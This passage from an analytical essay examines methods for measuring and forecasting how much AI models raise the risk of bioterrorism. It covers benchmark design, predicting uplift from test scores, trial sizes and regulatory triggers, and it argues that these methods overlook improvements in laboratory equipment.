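*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents, makes the clearest request to consider future technology. One of its design principles is that threat models should reflect past attempts at bioterrorism as well as "future capabilities enabled by new technology". The principle sets no time horizon or minimum likelihood for that technology, so a designer could meet it by considering a synthesizer due next year or a fully automated laboratory that nobody has built.

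An evaluator who follows this principle has to answer the objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which found much of the existing research speculative and called for testable threat models. A threat model is harder to test if it includes technology that doesn't exist yet. *ABC-Bench* partly avoids this problem by using the principle to choose tasks. An AI agent can attempt a task today even if the task matters mainly because of a future machine.

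Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to vary how people use a model, such as with more training, better software around it and more computing power for each answer, to find out when uplift becomes dangerous. They don't extend this to laboratory equipment or services. But the same design would work for any machine already on sale, since researchers could give it to some participants in both the AI group and the control group.

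### Forecasting uplift from test scores

Human trials take months, and new models come out faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, which are cheap to obtain:

uplift = β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights β from past trials, then apply them to a new model's scores to predict its uplift. They would run another human trial as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift passed a preset level.

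The formula for predicting uplift from a model's test scores needs more trials than anyone has run. Vaccaro and colleagues' survey lists nine uplift ratios from five studies. It also shows that the ratio can vary for a single model. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the model an uplift of 2.1 for drafting acquisition plans, but its report on Claude Opus 4, later in 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an uplift of 1.5 on the same kind of task. The formula would have to predict the same uplift both times.

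Old tests also stop distinguishing between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. If two models score near 100% on a test, the formula can't use it to tell them apart.

A more basic limitation is that the weights reflect the laboratory where the trials took place. If a new machine makes a model's advice twice as useful, the model's test scores and predicted uplift stay the same. The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has a similar limitation. It uses panels of human and simulated experts to link each level of AI capability to values in a risk model, so that anyone can immediately estimate the risk of a new AI system. The link holds only while other factors affecting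 the risk stay roughly as the experts assumed.

### The size of effect worth detecting

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to decide on the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as fivefold, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a study finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

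The size of a trial depends largely on the size of the effect it needs to detect. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, as in Active Site's internet group, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 56 people per group for a fivefold uplift and about 530 for a doubling. Active Site's groups had 76 and 77 people, so by this formula its trial was large enough to detect a fivefold uplift but not a doubling.

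But fivefold is a judgement about present conditions. If equipment improves enough that 20% of novices succeed without AI, a fivefold uplift would mean that all of them succeed with it. A doubling would then add 20 successes per hundred attempts, compared with fewer than seven at today's rate. Researchers who choose an effect size without specifying the time period it should cover may design a trial that is too small for the conditions in which people will use the model.

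### Repeat tests and triggers

The proposals name several events that should lead to further action, and nearly all are results from testing AI models. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to require a review when uplift passes a set ratio, or when a model shows a kind of ability that earlier generations lacked. They also suggest that national AI safety institutes pool results from different developers, which could reveal an industry-wide trend that no single company would see. Righetti's thresholds are also trial results, and STREAM asks developers to state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability.

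A trigger of this kind works only if someone runs the test. If a better synthesizer goes on sale while a developer is between models, there is no new score, the predicted uplift doesn't change, and nobody has to repeat the human trial. Even a repeat might not set off a trigger based on a ratio if the machine helped both groups equally. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend funding studies that follow the same users over several generations of models. The researchers running those studies would be well placed to notice when a participant succeeded because of a new machine, if they recorded the equipment as well as the model.
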